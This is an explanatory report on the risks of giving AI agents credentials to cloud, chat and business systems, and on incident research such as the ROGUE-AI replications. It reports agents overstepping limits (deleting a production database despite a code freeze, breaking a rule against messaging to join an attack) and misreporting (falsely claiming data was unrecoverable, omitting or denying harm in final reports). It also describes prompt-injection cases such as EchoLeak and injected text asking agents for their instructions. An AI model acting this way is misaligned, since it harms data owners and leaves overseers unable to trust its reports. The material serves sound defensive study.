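# Risks of giving AI agents access to cloud accounts, messaging, browsers and business systems, and how to limit them

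## How an agent acts on business systems, and whose authority it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. These tools may let it run commands in a cloud account, read a shared folder, send an email or click through a website in a browser where someone has already signed in. Companies give agents this access because their work requires it. But an error by the model, or a line of text from a stranger that the agent reads, can cause the agent to delete data or send it to the wrong people. The extent of the possible damage depends mostly on the tools' permissions, which the owner of the systems sets.

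*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A plain chatbot has no tools and only takes in and returns text, so if it recommends deleting a file, a person has to delete it. Many products that people call chatbots now have tools, and those count as agents. An ordinary script does act on systems, but its author fixed the steps in advance.

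That difference makes it harder to decide which permissions an agent needs. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) pointed out in an April 2026 security post that a reviewer of a conventional program can read the source code, find every call the program makes and grant exactly what those calls need. An agent's code shows which tools are available, but not which ones the model will use each time it runs or what it will do with them.

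A hypothetical company keeps its servers and data with AWS, and its documents and chat with Microsoft 365. Every Monday, its cloud-cost agent reads the company's cloud spending, lists storage that looks idle, saves a report in SharePoint (Microsoft's document store for organisations) and posts a summary in a channel of Teams, the workplace chat program. Some months later, a manager who likes the reports asks the agent to delete the idle storage too. A script could fetch and total the bill, but the company wants a model to judge questions such as whether a disk that no server has read since March is abandoned or is somebody's only backup.

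### The path of one request

Suppose a member of the finance team asks this agent, midweek, which storage is idle.

1. The question reaches the runtime, the ordinary software that surrounds the model. The runtime puts together one long text from the question, the agent's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. On Mondays a timer starts the same process and no person need be present.
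2. The model processes this text and returns a tool call, which is one request to a system outside the model. It consists of the name of a tool and some arguments, here an instruction to list the storage in a particular account.
3. A program outside the model carries out the call. This program holds a credential: a password, key, token or saved sign-in that lets its holder act on a system. It sends the request to AWS under that credential.
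4. AWS checks the credential and its permissions, and returns the list or an error.
5. The runtime adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again. It might next look up when each disk was last in use. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". Most tools run through code that belongs to the company deploying the agent. A few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, where several calls may finish before anything comes back to the company's program. Where each tool's code runs matters because somebody can refuse or log a call there.

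The model does not need to see the credential. It receives a description of the tool and, later, the result. This keeps the credential out of the conversation but does little to limit the agent, because the program in step 3 will normally use the credential for any valid call the model produces.

That program often takes one of two forms. The older is a cloud command-line interface (CLI), such as those for AWS and Microsoft's Azure, which creates, changes and deletes cloud resources. An agent with command-line access can issue the same commands as an engineer. The newer form is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by other programs. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, one connector for many devices. The standard has spread fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*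 (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

MCP standardises how an agent connects to a system but doesn't change whose authority the agent uses. The MCP server that AWS runs can reach more than 15,000 AWS operations, and according to AWS it uses the user's own credentials and needs the same permissions as a direct call. An agent that moves from the command line to this server therefore keeps the same permissions unless someone changes the policies.

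### What the cloud service checks

Step 4 includes two checks. Authentication establishes who is sending the request, and authorization decides whether that sender may take the requested action. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second, just as an employee's valid badge may not open the server room.

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of AWS that handles permissions. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, each request includes the action, the resource, and the principal, which is the person or program that sent it. The request also includes details about the circumstances, such as the network address and the time, and about the resource, such as its name or the labels its owner has attached. AWS checks this information against the customer's policies. It refuses every ordinary request by default, so a policy has to allow the action, and a rule that explicitly denies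 the action overrides any rule that allows it.

The list has no field for the purpose of the request. Whether the cost agent deletes an abandoned disk or the disk that holds the customer database, AWS receives a deletion request from a known sender with the right permission, and only the disk name differs. A policy can distinguish the two requests only if somebody wrote the difference into it beforehand, for instance by labelling the disks that nobody may delete.

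AWS has narrowed this gap a little. It now marks requests that come through the MCP servers it manages, and customers can write policies that refer to the mark. The company in the example could let its engineers delete storage but deny the same deletion when it comes through the agent's server. The mark records how the request arrived but still not why it was made, and it is absent when an agent uses the command line directly.

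A token is a string of characters that a system issues after a sign-in and accepts with later requests, usually until the token expires. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, often for a limited time. A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits and the resources on which it permits them. Least privilege is the principle that a user or program should hold only the permissions its work requires.

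Scopes are often much wider than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a common type of access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. By default, the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach.

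AWS warns of a similar problem in the cloud, where developers often let an agent use whatever credentials are already on their machine, including administrator roles and roles for production (the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on). Administrator roles are broad because people are expected to think before deleting something, but an agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds. AWS therefore advises assuming that an agent could use any permission it holds, whatever its instructions say. The model receives those instructions as text, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override them.

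### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their authority on other people's behalf long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let each user name a file for debugging output, and one day a user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

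The user had no right to change that file. The compiler had that right for another reason, but it could not specify that its own authority applied to writing the statistics and the user's to writing the debugging output. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program that uses authority the requester lacks, either by mistake or because someone tricks it.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission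 to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would then have had no such reference to give the compiler. Most business systems instead match names against lists of permissions, much as Tymshare's did.

The AWS documentation gives a modern example that resembles the cost agent. In it, a customer hires an outside firm to track daily cloud spending and gives the firm a role in its account. The firm does the same work for many other customers, so one customer could get the firm to use the access that another customer gave it. AWS offers an extra identifier for each relationship between the firm and a customer to prevent this.

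With an agent, authority passes through more steps. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asks, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Suppose an analyst at the invented company is allowed to view the cloud bill but not to delete storage. The analyst asks the agent in Teams to clear out some old disks. If the agent's credential permits deletion and nothing checks the request against the analyst's own permissions, the agent deletes the disks. The analyst may have meant no harm and may not have known about the restriction.

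One partial remedy is delegated access, in which the agent acts on behalf of a person and within that person's permissions. Under this arrangement, Microsoft requires both the application and the user to be authorized for the request, so the analyst's deletion would fail. Delegation does not help when an administrator's agent misunderstands the task. Letting an agent use a person's permissions and giving it its own account both have drawbacks.

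David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (the agency publishes only an initial), argues that a language model is also a worse deputy than a compiler. His December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls the models "inherently confusable" because they do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read. He doubts that anyone can fully fix this confusion, although engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, and he advises designers to limit what the system can do when the model goes wrong. He adds that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

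### Two routes to harm

An agent can do damage through its own mistake or because of prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in something the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures, describes a well-known case of each. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Microsoft's office programs, leak data without the user clicking anything in the message. The registry found no documented harm to a customer in the Copilot case.

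The Replit deletion shows that the first route can look like ordinary work. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They asked agents to fix a bug in a demonstration program whose tests used the same database as the live site. Careful programmers run the tests after a fix, but here that wiped the production records. Current models wiped them in about half of the sessions. In a control version that differed only in giving the tests a temporary database, no records were lost in any of the 15 sessions. The agents were doing their assigned task, but they had access to a production credential and the test command used it.

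Those sessions contained no hostile instructions, so a filter that looks for them would have found nothing. This is a practical reason to judge a safeguard against each of the two routes separately, especially since 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied had no attacker. A narrower credential helps against both routes, because an agent that cannot reach the production database will not wipe it, whether prompted by a bad guess or a stranger's email. Narrower credentials also help against a related danger that AWS describes, in which an outsider tampers with the tool itself and the altered tool uses the agent's permissions directly.

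The invented cost agent can go wrong in either of these ways. AWS gives a similar example of the first, in which an agent studying storage costs concludes that busy production data is unused and deletes it to save money. While the agent can only read the storage and write a report, the error appears only in the report, where someone in the Teams channel may well spot it. Once the manager's request brings permission to delete, the same error can lead the agent to delete the data.

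## What recorded incidents show about the causes of harm

The cost agent could delete the wrong storage through its own error or because an outsider's text steered it. Public reports of agent incidents give some idea of which cause has done more damage so far. The most thorough study of these reports is by Wang and colleagues. Their system, ROGUE-AI, collects incident reports, rebuilds some of the incidents offline and tests whether the reported cause produces the harm.

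ROGUE-AI is made up largely of language-model agents. Some of them searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Others compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as the affected company's own account. They confirmed 168 reports as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. For example, one headline blamed an AI agent for wiping a completed season of a Swedish TV series, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that people had made the mistake. The researchers then excluded incidents in which the agent's own choice did not cause the harm, in which a malicious owner intended the harm, or which they could not reproduce without training a model, leaving 199.

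### Actual losses and demonstrated attacks

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real harm. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products on the market. The rest came from AI vendors' own evaluations (28) and from reports of attack campaigns against agents (10).

The 72 harmful incidents and the 89 demonstrations differ widely in both cause and outcome. Of the incidents, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection, whereas 76 of the demonstrations were prompt injection and only one had no attacker. The most common harm in the incidents was that data disappeared (32 of 72), while prompt injection in the demonstrations mostly exposed data (44 of 76).

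Two causes, wrong target and unchecked authority, account for 44 of the 72 harmful incidents. In wrong-target incidents (23), the agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. For example, a coding agent removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In unchecked-authority incidents (21), the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. In one case, coding agents published internal screenshots in public code repositories through employees' accounts. Agents that went beyond their task caused 10 more incidents, and agents that broke an explicit rule from their user caused 7.

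Language models assigned these causes from summaries of the reports. When one of the models labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier answers, its labels matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the cause in only 55. The absence of attackers is therefore a more reliable finding than the exact split between causes. The labelling rules also allowed "unchecked authority" to be chosen as the cause only when no other cause fitted. Many of the wrong-target incidents probably lacked a check as well, and a person asked to confirm the action might have noticed the wrong database name.

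The researchers counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 between January and October 2026. Incidents with an attacker grew much less, from 50 to 59. More people were using agents in 2026 and more journalists were writing about them, so the increase doesn't mean that agents became more likely to make mistakes.

### The Replit deletion

The victim, the vendor and several incident catalogues all published accounts of the Replit case of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Neither he nor his colleagues had realised that the preview, the development work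 and the live site all used the same database. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands against that shared database.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false. Fortune reported that he recovered it by hand, and The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

Not all incident catalogues reported the recovery correctly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the agent's false claim delayed it. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, refers to "permanent data loss" in its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Anyone who counts losses from such entries without checking the sources will overcount.

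Within days Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases. Its documentation now states that the agent's sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr judged that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but still saw no way to enforce a code freeze on the platform. The fix limited what the agent could access but did little to make it follow instructions.

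Other companies later had the same kind of loss. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

An account like SaaStr's cannot establish whether the shared database made the difference or whether a careless agent would have destroyed something anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore build two versions of an incident. The incident version contains the hazard that the report blames. The other version, the matched control, keeps the task and whatever makes the risky action attractive, but removes the hazard. They run the same model several times in both and subtract the control's harm rate from the incident version's. The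 difference estimates how much of the harm comes from the hazard:

effect of the hazard = (share of sessions with harm when the hazard is present) − (share with harm when it is absent)

In the Replit rebuild, the two versions differ only in which database the tests use, and a code freeze applies in both.

Before testing any model, the researchers ran a deliberately reckless script on both versions. The script had to cause the harm in the incident version and be unable to cause it in the control. After each session, ordinary code checked the files, database rows or sent mail to determine whether harm had occurred. The agent's own account did not count, because it can be unreliable. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

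In the Replit rebuild, the agents wipe the records by running tests to check a bug fix, which shows that a routine step can cause data loss when a database is shared. The cause differs from that in Lemkin's case, where the agent reportedly ran destructive commands after seeing empty results.

About half of the sessions ended with the records gone, but the rate also varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did not wipe them in any of 60 repeated sessions, and its GPT-5.6-sol did not in any of three. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped them in one of three sessions, so most of the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

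### How often models repeated the mistakes

The team built 108 of these replications, covering 96 incidents, and ran those five models three times in each version. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of the incident sessions ended in the reported harm, compared with at most 1% of the control sessions, which lacked the hazard. GPT-5.6-luna, at the low end, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions.

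These rates come from situations in which an agent had already failed once, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent will do damage in ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but this is not the failure rate of current models. At least one of the five models repeated the harm in 57 replications. The researchers later reproduced it in another 39, 23 by using older or weaker models and 16 by first changing the replication, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

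All five models caused harm in the same 18 replications, and in another 51, none did. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain 2%. A company choosing among models of this generation would do better to spend its time on what the agent can access than on which vendor's model it runs.

Malicious or altered components (tools and packages the user had installed) caused harm most often, in 49% to 73% of sessions. Unchecked authority caused harm in 29% to 44%, wrong target in 17% to 21%, and prompt injection in 0% to 28%.

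On every model, replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with prompt injection, although the difference for DeepSeek's model was only one percentage point. When attacks through malicious components are also counted, attacks caused more harm than accidents on three of the five models, though in some cases only slightly. The finding that accidents cause more harm therefore applies to the comparison with prompt injection, not with attacks in general. A company that lets its agent install tools from strangers has a serious problem even if the model ignores malicious instructions in emails.

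### Why the agents took the harmful step

In the transcripts, the harmful step usually served the user's task, and the agent did not recognise the hazard. The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent never named the hazard before acting, even though in 64 of these sessions a tool had already returned output that revealed it.

Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model failed most often and changed one thing at a time to find out what would have helped. Without a change, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. One change that helped all five was a note after each tool output that stated both the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests drops the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, but another model still did so in 62%.

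Stating the consequence in the note mattered. Harm stayed at 58% to 82% when the note gave only the fact. It stayed at 83% to 98% with a note of the same length about something else, so the agents were not just responding to extra text. Repeating the user's rule left harm at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe way to do the job helped little unless the task mentioned it. When a test command that used a temporary database was available but the task didn't mention it, harm stayed between 67% and 100%. Naming such an alternative cut harm to between 17% and 60%. Removing pressure from the task also reduced harm, most of all for the two GPT models, and brought GPT-5.6-sol down to 16%.

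Rules also failed in a replication of another incident. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation set up a shared message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wang and colleagues replicated only the messaging. In one run, 50 agents lacked a key they needed for their task, and a rule forbade them to message other workers, but 39 of them posted on the board.

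For the cost agent, a comparable warning would appear next to each disk in the storage listing. One might read, "This disk holds the only backup of the payroll system and cannot be recovered after deletion." But anyone who knows enough to write that warning can also label the disk so that an AWS policy blocks its deletion. Warnings are most useful when a tool's author knows about a danger that its users do not.

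Warning the agent about a hazard will not help every model equally. The researchers also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and let the same model choose again under different edits. In 53 sessions, the agent had not seen the hazard, and a warning at least halved the harm. In 42 others, 37 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model repeated the step even when the hazard was stated just before it.

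### Four kinds of defence

The researchers ran about half the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of them, they also wrote an adaptive variant, in which the same harmful action takes a different form. The table gives session totals across all five models, calculated from the results of Wang and colleagues.

| Kind of defence | What it does | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adaptive variant |
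|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Gives the model a rule, marks outside text as untrusted, or has another model watch the actions | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools | Limits calls outside the model, for example with lists of allowed actions, narrower credentials or spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation | Asks a simulated user before the agent acts | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
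| Data-flow tracking | Follows where data came from and restricts where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

The replications tested different defences, so small differences between rows mean little. Instructions and labels did worst mainly because of Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which account for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions.

The weak result for checks on tools under the adaptive variants should be interpreted carefully, because this category combines narrow credentials with filters that look for certain text. According to Wang and colleagues, the harm mostly returned where a check depended on the form an action took. One filter, for example, scanned outgoing messages for account balances but did not scan attachments. A credential that cannot reach the payroll database does not have this gap, because rewording a request does not give the credential more access.

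A check outside the model can also catch things the model has no way to notice. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description and compared at every call.

Confirmation prevented all harm, but it sometimes kept a model from finishing its task. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 18 of 27 (67%) with data-flow tracking and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped and waited at the confirmation or that the simulated user declined a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27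 (78%) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66%) without it. The tasks in the two groups differed, so confirmation may not have helped these four models, but there is no sign that it hindered them.

The simulated user was also ideal, approving only what the task required and never getting tired. A finance manager with thirty requests to approve in one morning will do worse.

### Newer models, real products and failed replications

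Wang and colleagues later ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same replications. It also avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made. This comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error removed the other 15. None of the six models was among the strongest on the market by December 2026. Sonnet 5.5's better results suggest that the 18% to 33% range may overstate how often newer models repeat these mistakes.

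Most of the sessions ran in simulated environments with a single simple runtime, which could make the models look worse or better than they are in a finished product. To check this, the researchers ran ten of the destructive replications on two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and left them unattended. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All six cases came from one replication, in which the agent deletes files after copying only their empty placeholders. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission. The same models caused harm about as often in the researchers' own runtime (3 and 4 of 30 sessions), which is some evidence that the simulated results carry over to real products, at least for this kind of task.

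Twelve replications never produced the harm on any model. Seven concerned destructive actions or cloud operations, including a deletion that press reports attributed to Amazon's coding tool Kiro. For most of these, the public report includes the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess at the earlier conversation. In the other five, which include EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, no model took the reported step. A failed replication is a reason to place less weight on a report's explanation, though it does not prove the report false.

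The method's results also depend on how the test is built. When a second model rebuilt the tests for 11 incidents without seeing the original tests, the two versions agreed for only 6 of them on whether the incident happened again. The pooled results are more reliable than the result for any one incident.

### What a catalogue can count

ROGUE-AI and *The Agent Incident Registry*, which has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, cover only what people made public. The registry's curators warn that its records can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The records also can't show that a safeguard works, because companies seldom report errors that a safeguard stopped.

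In the registry, 54% of the records involving fully autonomous agents describe real harm, compared with 8% of those involving agents that needed approval. This difference is not strong evidence that approval prevents harm, because nearly all the records in the approval group are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve a victim. Only two records in that group describe an attack in the wild or an accidental failure.

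A few publishers can also change the results substantially. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. Without the ten most frequent sources, the share rises to 40%. The curators disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of published attacks on agents, also cautions that its counts describe the literature, not how common an attack is.

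Which cases a list includes matters as much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and in all of them an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. The list therefore leaves out agents that caused harm while trying to follow instructions, such as the one that ran the tests on the wrong database.

The registry and ROGUE-AI differ on how often attackers are involved. Of the registry's 81 harmful records, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 were failures without an adversary. ROGUE-AI found an attacker in only 10 of its 72 incidents. Part of the gap probably comes from scope. The registry starts three years earlier and has a category for misuse, while ROGUE-AI excludes incidents in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted. It would therefore be rash to conclude from ROGUE-AI that six out of seven agent losses are accidents,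 though accidents make up a large share of the known harm in both collections.

### Why attacks still matter

Both collections show that published attacks rarely harm anyone. In the registry, only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' disclosures or demonstrations involved real harm. This is mostly because security researchers look for a weakness, show that it works on a test account and report it to the vendor. Accidents become public when the damage is visible, such as when a company loses its database and its customers notice. Data theft leaves the original data in place, so the owner may not notice, and some successful attacks may never enter any catalogue.

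Whether an attack happens also depends on whether attackers think it is worth the effort. *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes Google's search of a public web archive for text aimed at AI systems. Much of the text was pranks, business promotion or requests that agents stay away. A few pages contained attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude, and Google saw little use of the advanced techniques researchers had already published. Malicious cases still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attacks become cheaper. The archive does not include emails or most social media, so the search could not count attacks there.

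Attempts at indirect prompt injection are common. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected about 15,300 prompt injection strings from live web pages. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) that criminals were developing tools to target agents this way.

Better models explain some of the low losses. In twelve of Wang and colleagues' replications, which copied published prompt injection attacks on real products, the five main models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The researchers restored missing details in eight of these replications, and five of the eight attacks then succeeded against an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. A company that runs an older model to save money gives up some of this protection. A count that gives each incident equal weight also doesn't reflect that an attack, unlike an accident, can be aimed at the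 most valuable target and repeated after a failure.

Hostile or unwanted instructions can also come from a service the agent's owner already uses. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) described a developer whose ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned text asking his AI agent for his login name, details of his code repository and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said that the text was a measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The cost agent makes a similar query to AWS every Monday, and its model reads whatever text comes back.

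## Choosing the agent's identity and credentials

When the cost agent queries AWS, the answer depends on the account it uses. Somebody should choose that account, but often the agent runs by default under the sign-in of the developer who started it.

### Three ways to act in Microsoft 365

Microsoft says an agent can act on behalf of a user, as an application, or with its own user account. These options differ in whose permissions the agent uses. In Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, all three start from an agent identity, which is an account that belongs to the agent itself.

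| | On behalf of a user | As an application | With its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Only what the agent's delegated permissions and the user's own permissions both allow | What an administrator has granted to the agent | What people share with it, and what its groups can open |
| How long access lasts | 60 to 90 minutes per access token, often renewable | Until someone removes the permission or it expires | Until someone removes it, and it tends to grow |
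| What the log shows | A background sign-in by the user, with an agent label | Activity by an application's account, with an agent label | Activity by a user, with an agent label |
| When the responsible employee leaves | The agent loses access when the last token runs out | The agent keeps running | The agent keeps running |

Microsoft logs an agent's activity under the nearest ordinary kind of account and adds a field that identifies it as an agent's. A delegated sign-in appears among the user's non-interactive sign-ins, next to those of the user's email program. A reviewer who doesn't filter on the agent field could easily mistake the agent's work for the employee's.

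Delegated access suits an agent that a person uses directly. The person signs in, the agent exchanges that sign-in for a token to the system it needs, and the system applies the person's permissions. Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* tells developers to send each user a link to consent to this access. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) records a later change to the documentation, which states that interactive consent requests from agent identities fail and that the permissions need approval in advance. An administrator therefore has to decide what delegated access an agent may have before anyone uses the agent.

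An agent may keep delegated access, which Microsoft calls "ephemeral", long after its first access token expires. Access tokens run out quickly, but the agent may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new ones without the user present. By default, Microsoft makes most refresh tokens valid for 90 days and issues a new one at each use, so an agent that runs every week could keep a user's access for years. Changing the user's password won't necessarily end that access, because Entra treats agents as confidential clients (programs that can keep a secret of their own), and their refresh tokens remain valid after a password change. An administrator has to revoke them.

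An agent that acts as an application can run without a user. Microsoft requires an administrator to grant its permissions, which stay the same whoever makes the request. This suits a scheduled job, but it brings back the confused deputy problem if the agent also takes requests from employees. The agent's software then has to check what each employee is allowed to see or change.

The agent's own user account is for cases where an application's account won't work. Microsoft's examples are a "digital employee" with a mailbox and chat access, and systems that accept only user accounts. The account has no password and cannot hold privileged administrator roles, and only the one agent identity attached to it can use it.

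This kind of agent accumulates access as colleagues forward it emails, share files with it and add it to groups. Anyone who can talk to the agent may then get answers based on everything it can reach, unless the company has put guardrails in place. If a director shares a salary spreadsheet with the agent, an intern might later get figures from it. This option was also the least mature of the three when Microsoft released Agent 365, its product for managing agents, in May 2026. Support for agents in team workflows was still in preview, while support for delegated agents and for those working behind the scenes was generally available.

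### When the responsible employee leaves

If the Monday report ran on the finance manager's account, it would stop soon after she left. Once an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, Microsoft issues no new tokens for it, and existing access tokens expire. Some applications issue their own session after sign-in, which can last longer. Losing access this way is mostly good for security, but it leaves the finance team without the report.

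An agent with its own permissions keeps running, so someone has to stay accountable for it. Microsoft requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group who decides whether the organization still needs the agent. Technical owners, who manage the agent's settings and credentials, are optional.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to an agent's sponsorship when the sponsor leaves. One Entra guide says sponsorship transfers automatically to the sponsor's manager, while another lists the transfer as a task administrators can add to a workflow for departing staff. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such a workflow, the manager becomes responsible for the agent without being notified. The agent keeps its existing permissions.

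Setting up the workflow, with both the transfer and the notification emails, is safer than relying on the automatic behaviour. Making a group the sponsor also helps, since its members seldom all leave at once. The company can also use Entra's access packages to put an end date on much of the agent's access, so that a forgotten agent eventually loses that access.

A sponsor, such as a business manager, can disable a worrying agent but cannot restart it. If a sponsor disables an agent by mistake, an owner or administrator has to restore it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which records a September change to the documentation.

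### The AWS equivalents

AgentCore Identity, an AWS service, handles sign-ins for agents. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* describes two forms of access on a user's behalf. With user-delegated access, the user approves the agent's access to a service such as Google Calendar through a consent screen, and AWS stores the resulting credential. With on-behalf-of token exchange, the user signs in to the agent, which exchanges that sign-in for a token to another system. In AWS's example, an employee asks an agent for her benefits summary, and the HR application applies its existing rules and returns only her data.

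The second method is closer to Microsoft's delegated access. AWS made this method generally available in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) explains that the new token identifies both the user and the agent, so the receiving system can tell an employee's own request from one an agent made for her.

Machine-to-machine authentication corresponds to acting as an application: the agent signs in as itself, with permissions that someone configured beforehand. AWS recommends this for background and scheduled work. AWS doesn't list an equivalent to an agent with its own user account. It expects many agents to combine methods, for instance by reading a customer's records on the customer's behalf and the company's help articles as an application.

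Those methods are mainly for reaching applications. An agent normally uses an IAM role to reach AWS's own resources, such as storage and billing data. If the agent runs on AWS's hosting service, it gets a role from its environment, and the company chooses that role. AWS notes that if the agent runs on a developer's machine, the developer chooses the role. The activity log then records the developer's role, and the only sign that an agent made the request may be the mark that AWS's managed MCP servers add to it.

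A role belongs to the AWS account and remains after the employee who created it leaves, so the company has to track who is responsible for the role, much as Entra does with sponsors.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived tokens

A credential generally works for whoever presents it, including an agent that finds it in an old configuration file. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs under the developer's account and has a tool that reads files or runs commands. Unless something restricts that tool, the agent can read whatever the developer can, including saved keys. It then has the access someone gave it plus whatever any working key in those files allows.

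A key saved in an old file is a risk for as long as the key stays valid. AWS access keys do not expire, so one that a developer saved two years ago still works unless someone has disabled it. Temporary credentials, the alternative, last from a few minutes to several hours. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that AWS no longer recognises them after they expire. Human attackers also look for old keys, and exposed long-term credentials are the most common way in among the incidents that AWS's response team sees.

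A short credential lifetime doesn't limit the damage an agent can do while the credential is valid, and an agent can do a lot in an hour. It also helps less if the agent can get another token. An agent that runs commands on a machine where a developer is signed in can use that sign-in for as long as it lasts, even if no key is stored in a file.

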